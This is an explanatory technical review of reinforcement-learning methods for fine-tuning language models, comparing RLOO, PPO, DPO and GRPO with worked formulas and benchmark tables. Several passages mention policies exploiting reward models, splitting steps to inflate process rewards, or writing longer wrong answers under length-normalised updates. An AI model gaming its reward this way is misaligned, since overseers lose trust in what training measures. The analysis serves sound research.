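The update makes the response with the higher reward more likely and the other one less likely, and DPO's gradient contains the same difference in brackets. The two methods weight the pair differently. As Ahmadian and colleagues point out, RLOO uses the difference in reward. DPO uses $\beta$ times the probability that its implicit reward gives to the wrong choice. Because DPO's data record only which response was preferred, a narrow preference and an overwhelming one get the same weight if the policy's probabilities are the same.

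The KL penalty inside $R$ makes the comparison closer. With $r$ for the reward model's score and $\hat{r}$ for the implicit reward,

$$R_1 - R_2 = (r_1 - r_2) - (\hat{r}_1 - \hat{r}_2)$$

RLOO therefore moves two responses apart until their implicit rewards differ by as much as their scores do, and it pulls them back together if they overshoot. Take the pair from the account of DPO's gradient, with $\beta = 0.1$ and an implicit margin of 0.5. If the scores differ by 3, RLOO's weight is 1.25. If they differ by 0.5 it is zero, and if they differ by only 0.1 it is −0.2, which reverses the push. DPO's weight is 0.038 in all three cases. (The learning rate sets the overall scale, so what matters is how each weight varies.)

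For any group size $G$, RLOO's estimate is the average of the two-response update over all pairs in the group. For example, four responses with rewards (1, 0, 0, 0) form six pairs. Three of them pair the correct response with a wrong one, and the other three contribute nothing because both rewards are 0.

Unlike DPO, RLOO can't use pairs from just anywhere, because the proof above holds only if the current policy wrote every response.

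### The argument against PPO's machinery

Besides proposing a baseline that uses fewer computing resources, Ahmadian and colleagues argued that PPO's main components solve problems that mostly don't arise when fine-tuning a language model.

Earlier researchers had reported that REINFORCE had too much variance for text, where each step has tens of thousands of possible actions, but they had trained from random or weak starting points. A pretrained and fine-tuned model already gives nearly all of those actions very little probability. In the Llama model that Ahmadian and colleagues examined, about 60% of the probability at each step after the first token was on a single token, and more than 90% was on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000.

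This makes low variance plausible, but it only measures single tokens. If each token has a 60% chance of being the model's top choice, a 60-token response still departs from that choice about 24 times, so two responses to the same prompt can be quite different. Longer responses contain more departures, and variance matters more in long tasks.

A test of $\lambda$ gives more direct evidence. The team trained Llama-7B with PPO on dialogue, using $\lambda$ = 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased, so PPO did best at $\lambda = 1$, where it doesn't bootstrap and uses the critic only as a baseline. They concluded that reducing variance is not worth the bias. But an inaccurate critic would produce the same result, since low values of $\lambda$ rely most on its predictions. Either way, a team that gains nothing from bootstrapping can look for a baseline that takes less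 compute.

Clipping also made little difference. It affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and training went about as well without it. When the team also removed the probability ratio, performance stayed the same or rose slightly. This fits their picture of a policy that changes slowly, though their settings also made clipping less likely. They used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and took two gradient steps per batch, while InstructGPT's developers took eight. The ratio is exactly 1 at the first step, so clipping could only have an effect at the second.

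In most reinforcement learning problems, an action has unpredictable effects and may earn a reward before the end. When a language model writes a token, the only effect is that the text gets one token longer, and the reward model scores only the finished response. Ahmadian and colleagues therefore treat the whole response as one action with one reward, a set-up known as a bandit problem.

The gradient's expected value is the same whether we treat each token or the whole response as an action, but the noise can differ. Even at $\lambda = 1$, PPO's advantage for a token leaves out the KL penalties of earlier tokens, which that token can't affect, and its baseline depends on the text so far. RLOO uses the same advantage, $R_i - b_i$, for every token in a response, so it gives up whatever noise reduction PPO gets from these two differences.

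### Win rates against PPO and DPO

Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B to summarise Reddit posts and to answer in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, and trained Llama-7B on the dialogues only. In each of these three settings, every method that needed a reward model used the same one. GPT-4 compared each method's outputs on 1,000 test prompts with the dataset's reference summaries or preferred answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

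| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, four responses | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RAFT, two responses | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE, moving average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient with a critic as baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
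| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RAFT samples several responses and fine-tunes the policy only on the best one, whereas RLOO learns from all of them. RLOO did better at both group sizes in every column. Adding random noise to the rewards also hurt RAFT more, presumably because noise can give the wrong response the highest reward, and RAFT then trains on that response alone.

RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points, but results for the methods in between suggest that the critic wasn't the main cause of these gaps. The policy gradient with a critic as baseline has no clipping, probability ratio or bootstrapping, but it still trains a critic to predict the reward from every partial response. On Llama, it beat PPO by 20.3 points. Replacing its critic with a moving average added 3.0 more, and replacing the moving average with other responses added 8.8. Most of the 32.1-point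 gap on Llama therefore disappeared while the critic was still in place. Since clipping hardly mattered in the paper's other tests, PPO at $\lambda = 1$ should have scored about as well as the policy gradient with a critic.

Some of RLOO's lead over REINFORCE with a moving average may also come from its extra samples rather than its baseline. For the same number of training steps, RLOO with four responses generates twice as much text as with two, and presumably four times as much as PPO or REINFORCE with a moving average. Comparing PPO with REINFORCE with a moving average is fairer, because both need only one response per prompt. REINFORCE with a moving average beat PPO by 3.1, 8.7 and 23.3 points without a critic, though PPO's settings probably explain part of those margins too.

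Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. With 1,000 prompts, two methods need to differ by about four points before the gap is clearly more than noise. RLOO's lead over DPO is well above that threshold on summaries (11.3 points), just above it on Pythia dialogue (4.7) and below it on Llama (2.2). The results also don't establish that four responses are better than two, since the average over the three columns was 61.9 with four and 61.3 with two.

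### How well was PPO working?

The Llama dialogue result is the most striking but the least reliable. PPO's answers there averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses and 104.4 for DPO. The judging prompt asked GPT-4 which response was more helpful, and such short answers seldom are. The PPO run probably went wrong, so its 32.0% win rate is weak evidence of what PPO can do on this task.

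The team tuned PPO only lightly. They tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, though this imbalance made no difference because they settled on $10^{-6}$ for every method. A fuller search would have covered the critic's settings and the batch size. Xu and colleagues later showed on programming problems how much such tuning can matter.

The texts were also short. The fine-tuned models and reward models had a context of 512 tokens, and summarisation prompts could take up 448 of them, leaving as few as 64 for the summary. Short texts favour a method that gives every token the same advantage, because fewer tokens share the credit or blame.

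GPT-4 was the only judge, and the team did not check its choices against human ones. If GPT-4 favours longer answers, that would hurt PPO and help DPO, so RLOO's true lead over DPO on Llama could be larger than the narrow one measured. The team also didn't study over-optimisation of the reward model, which is a risk for any method that raises rewards faster.

### Replications and later uses

Hugging Face repeated the summarisation experiment for the release of its RLOO trainer. With two responses per prompt, its 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model won 78.7% of comparisons, against 74.2% in the original. The 1-billion-parameter version won 40.1%, up from 21.3% before reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that RLOO works, though not entirely independent, since Ahmadian contributed some of the code. It is weaker evidence that PPO is worse, because Hugging Face describes RLOO's win rate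 only as competitive with PPO's.

The same team found a numerical problem caused by treating the response as one action. Their RLOO trainer reused PPO's clipped loss, with one probability ratio for the whole response instead of one per token. In a common 16-bit format, the software that generates text and the pass that computes gradients give slightly different log-probabilities for the same token. An error of about 5% in a single token's ratio rarely reaches the 20% clipping limit. But the ratio for a response is the product of its token ratios, and over 50 tokens independent errors of that size grow to about 35%. Clipping removed the gradient for roughly 3% of the batch in PPO and 20–40% in RLOO. The share hardly changed when the team took more gradient steps per batch, which suggests the cause was rounding rather than a policy that had moved too far. Plain REINFORCE, with one step per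 batch, doesn't need the ratio.

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues at Google (2025) made a wider comparison in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*. They called the original paper's hyperparameter search "somewhat limited" and ran more than 3,500 training runs on the same two tasks, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They didn't include RLOO but did include its relatives. The table shows how often each trained model beat the starting model, with a 7-billion-parameter Gemma as judge.

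| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| Online DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE without a baseline | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| Actor-critic, without PPO's clipping | 56% | 59% |

PPO again scored below the simpler methods, this time without a collapse as obvious as the 16-token answers. Even REINFORCE with no baseline scored higher on both tasks, although the gaps of 6 and 8 points are within the noise for 200 prompts per model and a judge that is right about 70% of the time. Spangher and colleagues compared many algorithms but tried few settings for each. For PPO, they varied the learning rate, the KL penalty and the sampling temperature, but none of the critic's settings, so the result may again reflect an untuned critic.

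Together with the original experiments, this is fairly strong evidence that developers who don't want to tune a critic can train without one when responses are short. It doesn't show how a well-trained critic would have performed.

Hugging Face's TRL library still supported RLOO in mid-2026, according to its *RLOO Trainer* documentation page. Other researchers have also chosen REINFORCE-based methods to save computation, though not necessarily with RLOO's exact estimator. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train models to be helpful subject to a statistical test of harmlessness, and they chose a REINFORCE-based optimiser over PPO partly for this reason.

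Barnhart and colleagues found that training with RLOO, DPO or ORPO, a method related to DPO, did not change a model's covert racial bias much. They trained Llama 3 8B separately with each method. For RLOO, they used four responses per prompt and a reward model that ranked among the top ten on a public leaderboard. They then measured which personality traits and jobs each model associated with speakers of African American English and of Standard American English.

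## How does GRPO score a response against its group?

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each response's reward with the average reward of its group, the responses that the policy sampled for the same prompt. RLOO makes a similar comparison, but GRPO also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and keeps PPO's clipped objective.

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced GRPO at DeepSeek to train a language model for mathematics. They gave two reasons for dropping PPO's critic. A critic is typically about as large as the policy, so training it takes a lot of memory and computation. It may also be hard to train well, because it has to make an accurate prediction at every token while the reward model usually scores only the last one. GRPO instead uses the group's mean reward, which needs no training but replaces only the critic's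 prediction before the first token.

Shao and colleagues add that comparing responses within a group suits reward models, which are trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. A reward model's scores have no fixed zero point, so if it scores every response to one prompt two points too high, subtracting the group's mean removes the error.

### One round of GRPO

1. The policy samples $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to each prompt in a batch.
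2. A reward model or a rule gives each response one reward, $r_i$.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward $\bar{r}$ and divides by the standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

4. Every token of response $i$ gets the advantage $\hat{A}_i$.
5. The policy takes one or more gradient steps on the objective below.

Take the four attempts at a mathematics problem with rewards (1, 0, 0, 0). Their mean is 0.25 and their population standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong attempt has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$, gets 1.5 and −0.5.)

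If all four rewards are equal, the formula gives 0/0. The formula in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) adds a small constant to the standard deviation, so all the advantages are zero instead.

The objective, which the policy maximises, is the expected average of one score $J_i$ per response:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{J_1 + \dots + J_G}{G} \right], \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_t \Big\{ \min\big( \rho_{i,t} \hat{A}_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_i \big) - \beta\, k_{i,t} \Big\}$$

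Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio for token $t$ of response $i$, and the minimum is the same as in PPO. The factor $1/|y_i|$ averages over the response's tokens. This averaging and the division by the standard deviation both bias the updates, and later variants of GRPO change both steps. The last term, $k_{i,t}$, estimates the KL divergence from the reference model.

### The KL term

PPO for language models usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, so it ends up inside the advantages. Shao and colleagues made it a separate term to keep the advantages simple. Asadulaev and colleagues say that GRPO differs from PPO only in how it constructs the advantage, but the penalty has moved as well. For each token it is

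$$k_{i,t} = u_{i,t} - \log u_{i,t} - 1, \qquad u_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}$$

The formula comes from a 2020 blog post by Schulman. It is never negative, because $\log u$ is at most $u - 1$. It also equals the KL divergence on average when the current policy samples the tokens. The average of $u$ is then $\sum \pi_\theta \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta = 1$, so $u - 1$ averages to zero, and the average of $-\log u$ is the KL divergence by definition.

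Adding $u - 1$ makes the estimate less noisy. Suppose the policy gives each of two possible tokens a probability of 0.5, and the reference model gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The plain estimate $-\log u$ is 0.69 for the first token and −0.41 for the second, while GRPO's estimate is 0.19 and 0.09. Both estimates average to the KL divergence of 0.14, but GRPO's values are closer to it.

Differentiating $-\beta k$ gives $\beta(u-1)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta$. Averaged over the policy's samples, this is the gradient of a penalty on $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, the divergence in the opposite direction from the one $k$ estimates. The two directions give nearly the same gradient while the policy is close to the reference model, but they differ more as it moves away. If the policy has made a token ten times as probable as the reference model does, GRPO's term pushes it down with a strength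 of $0.9\beta$, while the ordinary penalty would use $2.3\beta$. If the policy has made the token one tenth as probable, GRPO's term pushes it up with a strength of $9\beta$ on the rare occasions when the policy samples it, while the ordinary penalty would again use $2.3\beta$.

Since $u$ is positive, the downward push on a token never exceeds $\beta$. Shao and colleagues used $\beta = 0.04$, which is small next to an advantage of 1.73, so the penalty can do little to hold back a token that keeps appearing in successful responses.

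### Clipping and the single update

In DeepSeekMath's training the policy took one gradient step on each batch of responses and then sampled new ones. At that step the policy is still the one that wrote the responses, so every probability ratio is exactly 1. That is inside the clipping range for any $\epsilon$, and both terms in the minimum equal $\hat{A}_i$. The gradient of $J_i$, response $i$'s part of the objective, is then

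$$\nabla_\theta J_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_t \Big( \hat{A}_i + \beta\,(u_{i,t} - 1) \Big) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

The clip has no effect here, so although Shao and colleagues present GRPO as a variant of PPO, they ran REINFORCE with a group baseline, rescaled advantages and a KL term. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) reports that standard implementations of PPO and GRPO typically take a single optimisation step per batch.

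### GRPO and RLOO line by line

| | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Mean reward of the other responses | Mean reward of the whole group |
| Scaling | None | Divides by the group's standard deviation |
| KL penalty | Subtracted from each reward, so part of the advantage | Separate term for each token |
| Tokens of a response | Summed | Averaged |
| Probability ratio | Unnecessary with one step per batch | One per token, clipped |

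The different baselines hardly matter. As the account of RLOO showed, subtracting the whole group's mean only shrinks the advantages by a constant factor, $(G-1)/G$. Dividing by the standard deviation changes more, because the divisor differs from prompt to prompt:

| Rewards | RLOO, correct | RLOO, wrong | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | −0.33 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
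| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0.33 | −1 | 0.58 | −1.73 |

In every row, the ratio between the advantages of correct and wrong responses is the same under both methods, so for a single prompt the two push the policy in the same direction (ignoring the KL penalty and the averaging over tokens).

GRPO's advantages also don't depend on the scale of the rewards. If a correct answer received a reward of 10 instead of 1, RLOO's advantages would be ten times as large, but GRPO's would stay the same. This is convenient with reward models, whose scores have no natural unit, but it discards information. With two responses per prompt, GRPO's advantages are always +1 and −1, whether the rewards are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.8. They show only which response was better, as a label in DPO's dataset does.

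### Rewards for each reasoning step

Shao and colleagues also tried GRPO with process supervision, in which a process reward model scores each step of a solution. The trainer normalises these scores using the mean and standard deviation across all the steps of all the solutions in the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones.

Suppose two solutions have two steps each. The steps score 0.9 and 0.8 in the first solution, and 0.9 and 0.2 in the second. The four scores have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.29.

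| | Score | Normalised score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution 1, step 1 | 0.9 | +0.69 | +1.03 |
| Solution 1, step 2 | 0.8 | +0.34 | +0.34 |
| Solution 2, step 1 | 0.9 | +0.69 | −1.03 |
| Solution 2, step 2 | 0.2 | −1.72 | −1.72 |

The mistake in the second solution gets the most negative advantage, and the sound step before it gets a less negative one. If the reward model had scored only the finished solutions, every token of the second would have had the same advantage. Process supervision therefore restores some of the credit assignment that GRPO loses by dropping the critic, but it requires a reward model that can judge unfinished work.

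Because the advantage is a sum, it probably also depends on how many steps a solution has. A policy could raise its advantage by splitting the same argument into more steps that each score above average.

In experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, process supervision did better than scoring only the outcome on both benchmarks that the team plotted.

### DeepSeekMath's training and results

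The main run started from DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B, which had already learned from worked solutions. Shao and colleagues took about 144,000 questions from that model's training data, all related to two English benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The policy wrote 64 responses of up to 1,024 tokens to each question. The batch size was 1,024, or 16 questions if that number refers to responses. The learning rate was $10^{-6}$.

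| Benchmark | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| MATH | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| MGSM-zh (Chinese) | 73.2% | 79.6% |
| CMATH (Chinese) | 84.6% | 88.8% |

The improvement on the two Chinese benchmarks is encouraging, since none of the GRPO questions came from them.

Shao and colleagues report no PPO run of their own, so they don't directly compare GRPO with PPO. Their results include two models that other teams had trained with PPO, Math-Shepherd-Mistral 7B and WizardMath-v1.1 7B, which both scored 33.0% on MATH. But those models started from Mistral 7B, and DeepSeekMath-Instruct was already almost 14 points ahead of them before any reinforcement learning. The paper is good evidence that training without a critic can work, but it doesn't show whether a critic would have worked better.

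The team compared GRPO with rejection sampling fine-tuning, which samples responses, keeps those with correct answers and trains on them as in supervised fine-tuning. In the 1.3-billion-parameter experiments, rejection sampling worked better when the responses came from the current policy than when they came from the starting model, especially late in training, when the two models differed more. GRPO did better than both versions, but it differed from them in more than one way. It penalised poor responses, and it used graded scores from a reward model rather than a rule that checked the answer.

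The team trained that reward model on the rule's own judgments, so the model learned to imitate a check that the team could already run. But it could give two correct solutions different scores, so GRPO could compare answers even when every answer in a group was right.

A reward model can become out of date as the policy changes, so Shao and colleagues also tried GRPO in rounds. After each round, they trained the reward model further on new responses from the policy, mixed with 10% of older data, and made the current policy the new reference model. Two rounds improved the 7-billion-parameter model's scores significantly, and most of the improvement came in the first round.

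### Majority voting and pass@K

To see what kind of improvement GRPO had produced, Shao and colleagues then sampled $K$ answers per question and measured accuracy in two ways. Maj@K counts a question as solved if the most common answer is correct, and pass@K counts it if any of the $K$ answers is correct. GRPO raised maj@K on both GSM8K and MATH but did not raise pass@K.

Suppose the policy gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. With many samples, the majority vote is usually wrong, but there is a 99% chance that at least one of ten samples is right (pass@10). If training changes these rates to 60% and 30%, the majority vote is usually right, but pass@10 barely changes. Shao and colleagues concluded that GRPO seemed to make the policy choose more reliably among answers it could already produce, and had not improved its fundamental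 abilities. They suspected their set-up was partly responsible, since they used only questions from the earlier supervised stage and a simple sampling method.

He and colleagues found a similar pattern in formal theorem proving. Their policy wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step, so a correct result can't be a lucky guess. After GRPO training with 32 attempts per theorem, the policy did much better than the starting model on held-out theorems when given 1 to 16 attempts, but worse when given several hundred.

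If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then pass@N, the same measure with $N$ attempts, is $1 - (1-p)^N$. Raising $p$ from 50% to 60% adds ten points to pass@1 but has no noticeable effect on pass@512. To improve pass@512, training has to help with theorems that the policy proves about once in 512 attempts. He and colleagues found that GRPO tended to reinforce correct proofs that were already among the most probable in their group, and hardly ever the rarest ones. They attributed this to the optimiser, because nothing in the objective favours probable proofs.

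Two changes helped. One was to reduce the reward for a correct proof by up to 25%, with larger reductions for more probable proofs. The other was to take two or three steps on each batch. Clipping then becomes useful, because the first step can push the probable proofs past the clipping limit, so that later steps work mainly on the rare ones. With 32 attempts at each of 9,600 training theorems, the untrained model proved 7,707 and ordinary GRPO proved 7,860. GRPO with both changes and a stronger KL penalty proved 8,065, though the extra steps made training considerably slower. So the failure to improve pass@K is at least partly due to training details.

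### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: rules in place of the reward model

GRPO became famous with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described its training that September in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*. They first trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

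The rewards came from two rules with equal weight. An accuracy reward checked the final answer to a mathematics problem or ran a program against test cases, and a format reward checked that the model had put its reasoning between designated tags. Once every response in a group uses the tags, the format reward cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Guo and colleagues avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model to prevent this would have taken more computation and complicated the process.

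This left two models, the policy and the reference model. According to the longer preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo et al., 2025), the policy has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. At 16 bytes per weight, a critic of that size would have added 10.7 TB of memory.

| Setting | DeepSeekMath | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | Reward model | Rules |
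| Responses per question | 64 | 16 |
| Longest response, in tokens | 1,024 | 32,768, later 65,536 |
| Responses per gradient step | 1,024 | 512 |
| Gradient steps before sampling again | 1 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| KL coefficient β | 0.04 | 0.001 |

Training took 10,400 gradient steps and about 5.3 million responses, roughly twenty times as many responses as InstructGPT's training used. Every 400 steps, the team replaced the reference model with the current policy. The KL penalty, already tiny, therefore penalized drift from the original model only during the first 400 steps.

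Clipping could have an effect in this run because the policy generated 8,192 responses at a time and trained on them in 16 minibatches. It used each response only once, but by the last minibatch it had already been updated 15 times. For DeepSeek-R1's first round of reinforcement learning, which had nearly the same settings, Guo and colleagues report $\epsilon = 10$, compared with the usual 0.2. The clipping range then runs from −9 to 11, but a ratio of two probabilities can't be negative, so the lower limit never applies. A token in a successful response stops contributing only when it has become 11 times as probable. They found that a smaller $\epsilon$ cut off the gradient for many tokens and made the model worse, while a larger one could make training unstable.

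On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, or 86.7% with majority voting, both well above the average for human competitors. Its responses also grew much longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, although none of these changes was directly rewarded. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when the team doubled the length limit, so some of the gain came from allowing longer responses.

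These results came from combining GRPO with a very large pretrained model, checkable questions, long responses and a great deal of computation, so we can't tell from them how much GRPO contributed. Guo and colleagues' separate comparison with PPO addresses that question more directly.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the return of the reward model

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed English with Chinese. To make a usable model, Guo and colleagues returned to DeepSeek-V3-Base and alternated supervised training with GRPO:

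1. They fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. They ran GRPO with rule-based rewards, including a new one for the share of words in the target language. This reward lowered performance slightly but made the reasoning easier to follow.
3. They sampled responses from the result, selected the best and added examples of other tasks such as writing. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts the total at about 800,000. They then did another round of supervised training.
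4. They ran GRPO again for 1,700 steps, with rules for reasoning questions and reward models for general requests.

The last stage used two reward models. The team trained one to score helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of responses judged by DeepSeek-V3, and the other to score safety, using 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. The team used them only in the last 400 steps, because longer training against the preference reward could lead the policy to exploit it.

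| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 before stage 4 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Stage 4 changed the mathematics scores by less than two points, but it raised AlpacaEval 2.0 by about 25 points and Arena-Hard by about 17. The Arena-Hard gain may be somewhat inflated. DeepSeek-V3 judged the helpfulness pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the policy trained towards a standard much like the benchmark's.

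### A choice of reward

DeepSeek-R1-Zero made GRPO and verifiable rewards look like one invention. The same person was behind both at DeepSeek: the preprint credits Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and with introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics. But GRPO replaces only the critic. Like PPO, it can use either kind of reward, and developers have tried all four combinations:

| | Reward model | Verifiable reward |
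|---|---|---|
| With a critic | InstructGPT | PPO runs by Xu and colleagues (programming) and Wei and colleagues |
| GRPO, no critic | DeepSeekMath, the end of DeepSeek-R1's training | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |

In DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, rules scored each attempt, and the model's other attempts only supplied the baseline. Popular accounts can blur this distinction, as when Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes GRPO as having the model score its own attempts.

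If every response in a group gets the same reward, the group contributes nothing apart from the KL term. This rarely happens with scores from a reward model, but it can happen often when rewards are 0 or 1. If the policy answers a question correctly 90% of the time, all 16 responses in a group are correct 19% of the time. At a success rate of 99%, this rises to 85%. GRPO with verifiable rewards therefore needs questions that the policy sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and a question that is useful early in training may stop being useful later.

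## Which parts of GRPO bias its updates, and how are they repaired?

GRPO's average update differs from the gradient of the expected reward, mainly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards and by the length of each response. Because these numbers vary, dividing by them changes how much each prompt and response counts. Clipping and the KL term also add errors. Groups whose responses all earn the same reward don't bias the update, but they waste computation. Repairs for all of these faults appeared in 2025, and the best-known successors to GRPO each adopt some of them.

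### Dividing by the standard deviation

Suppose that rewards are 1 or 0 and that a share $p$ of a group's responses are correct. Write $\bar{s}_+$ for the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the correct responses and $\bar{s}_-$ for the average over the wrong ones. If the trainer only subtracts the group's mean reward, and we ignore the averaging over tokens, the group's update is

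$$p(1-p)\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

The standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so dividing by it changes the factor in front from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma$. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove this for groups of any size in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

| Correct responses out of 16 | Factor from the division, 1/σ | Update size without it | Update size with it |
|---|---|---|---|
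| 8 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

An evenly split group still produces the largest update under both rules, but a group with one correct response has 23% of its influence without the division and 48% with it. The figures are the same for a group with 15 correct responses.

With large groups, GRPO in effect maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the prompts, where $p$ is now the policy's true success rate. Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Raising the success rate on a prompt from 1% to 2% increases this objective about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%, whereas the two improvements count equally under the ordinary objective.

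Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) called this a difficulty bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and proposed dropping the division. Bay and Yearick estimated the size of the bias using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would receive 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. The gap was smaller in a simulation with groups of eight, at 14.3% and 17.0%, because the answers in a small group for such a problem are often all correct or all wrong.

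Whether this does harm is less clear. Someone who wants a model to solve problems it rarely solves may want the extra weight. In the same simulation, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of problems to 99%, compared with 88% without the division. However, the simulation used a separate parameter for each problem instead of a language model, so progress on one problem couldn't help with another. GRPO may also have gained from larger steps, since $\sigma$ is never above 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update.

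Dividing by the standard deviation is harder to justify when rewards are continuous. Wei and colleagues point out that the standard deviations of such rewards can differ by orders of magnitude between groups, so the division can give great weight to groups whose responses are almost equally good. They therefore used GRPO without the division for their main results on simulated control tasks, but kept it in their language-model runs, where tests or answer checks supplied the rewards.

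Another repair is to divide all advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as in REINFORCE++, a critic-free method that Hu introduced in 2025. Because every prompt has the same divisor, the division no longer favours very easy or very hard prompts. It only rescales the step, and Adam largely cancels that rescaling. But subtracting only the batch's mean reward brings back the moving-average problem described in the account of RLOO, where a poor response to an easy prompt can get a positive advantage. A variant of REINFORCE++ avoids this by subtracting each group's mean before normalising over the batch.

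### Dividing by response length

GRPO averages over the tokens of a response, so each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as a token of a wrong 100-token answer. To see what the policy learns from this, write the update for one response as

$$\frac{\hat{A}_i}{|y_i|}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

This is the ordinary policy gradient for a reward of $\hat{A}_i / |y_i|$. With an advantage of −1, a wrong answer has an effective reward of −0.01 if it has 100 tokens and −0.001 if it has 1,000. When the policy can't solve a problem, it can therefore raise its effective reward by writing a longer wrong answer. Among correct answers, shorter ones get a larger effective reward.

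Liu and colleagues suspected that the length division was partly responsible for the steady growth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses during training, which many readers had taken as a sign that the model was learning to reason at length. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with GRPO and with their own version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which drops both divisions. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Under Dr. GRPO, they also grew at first, but their growth slowed when the reward's did. On five benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and was about as accurate.

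So the repair reduced token use without making the model better at mathematics. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further trained on mathematical text. With GRPO, reward and response length rose together, which could easily be mistaken for the emergence of long reasoning.

Liu and colleagues checked the PPO code in five open-source projects, including TRL, and found that, like GRPO, all five divided by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. They suggest that the practice came from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and averaging over tokens is harmless. They fix this by dividing by a constant instead, such as the maximum response length.

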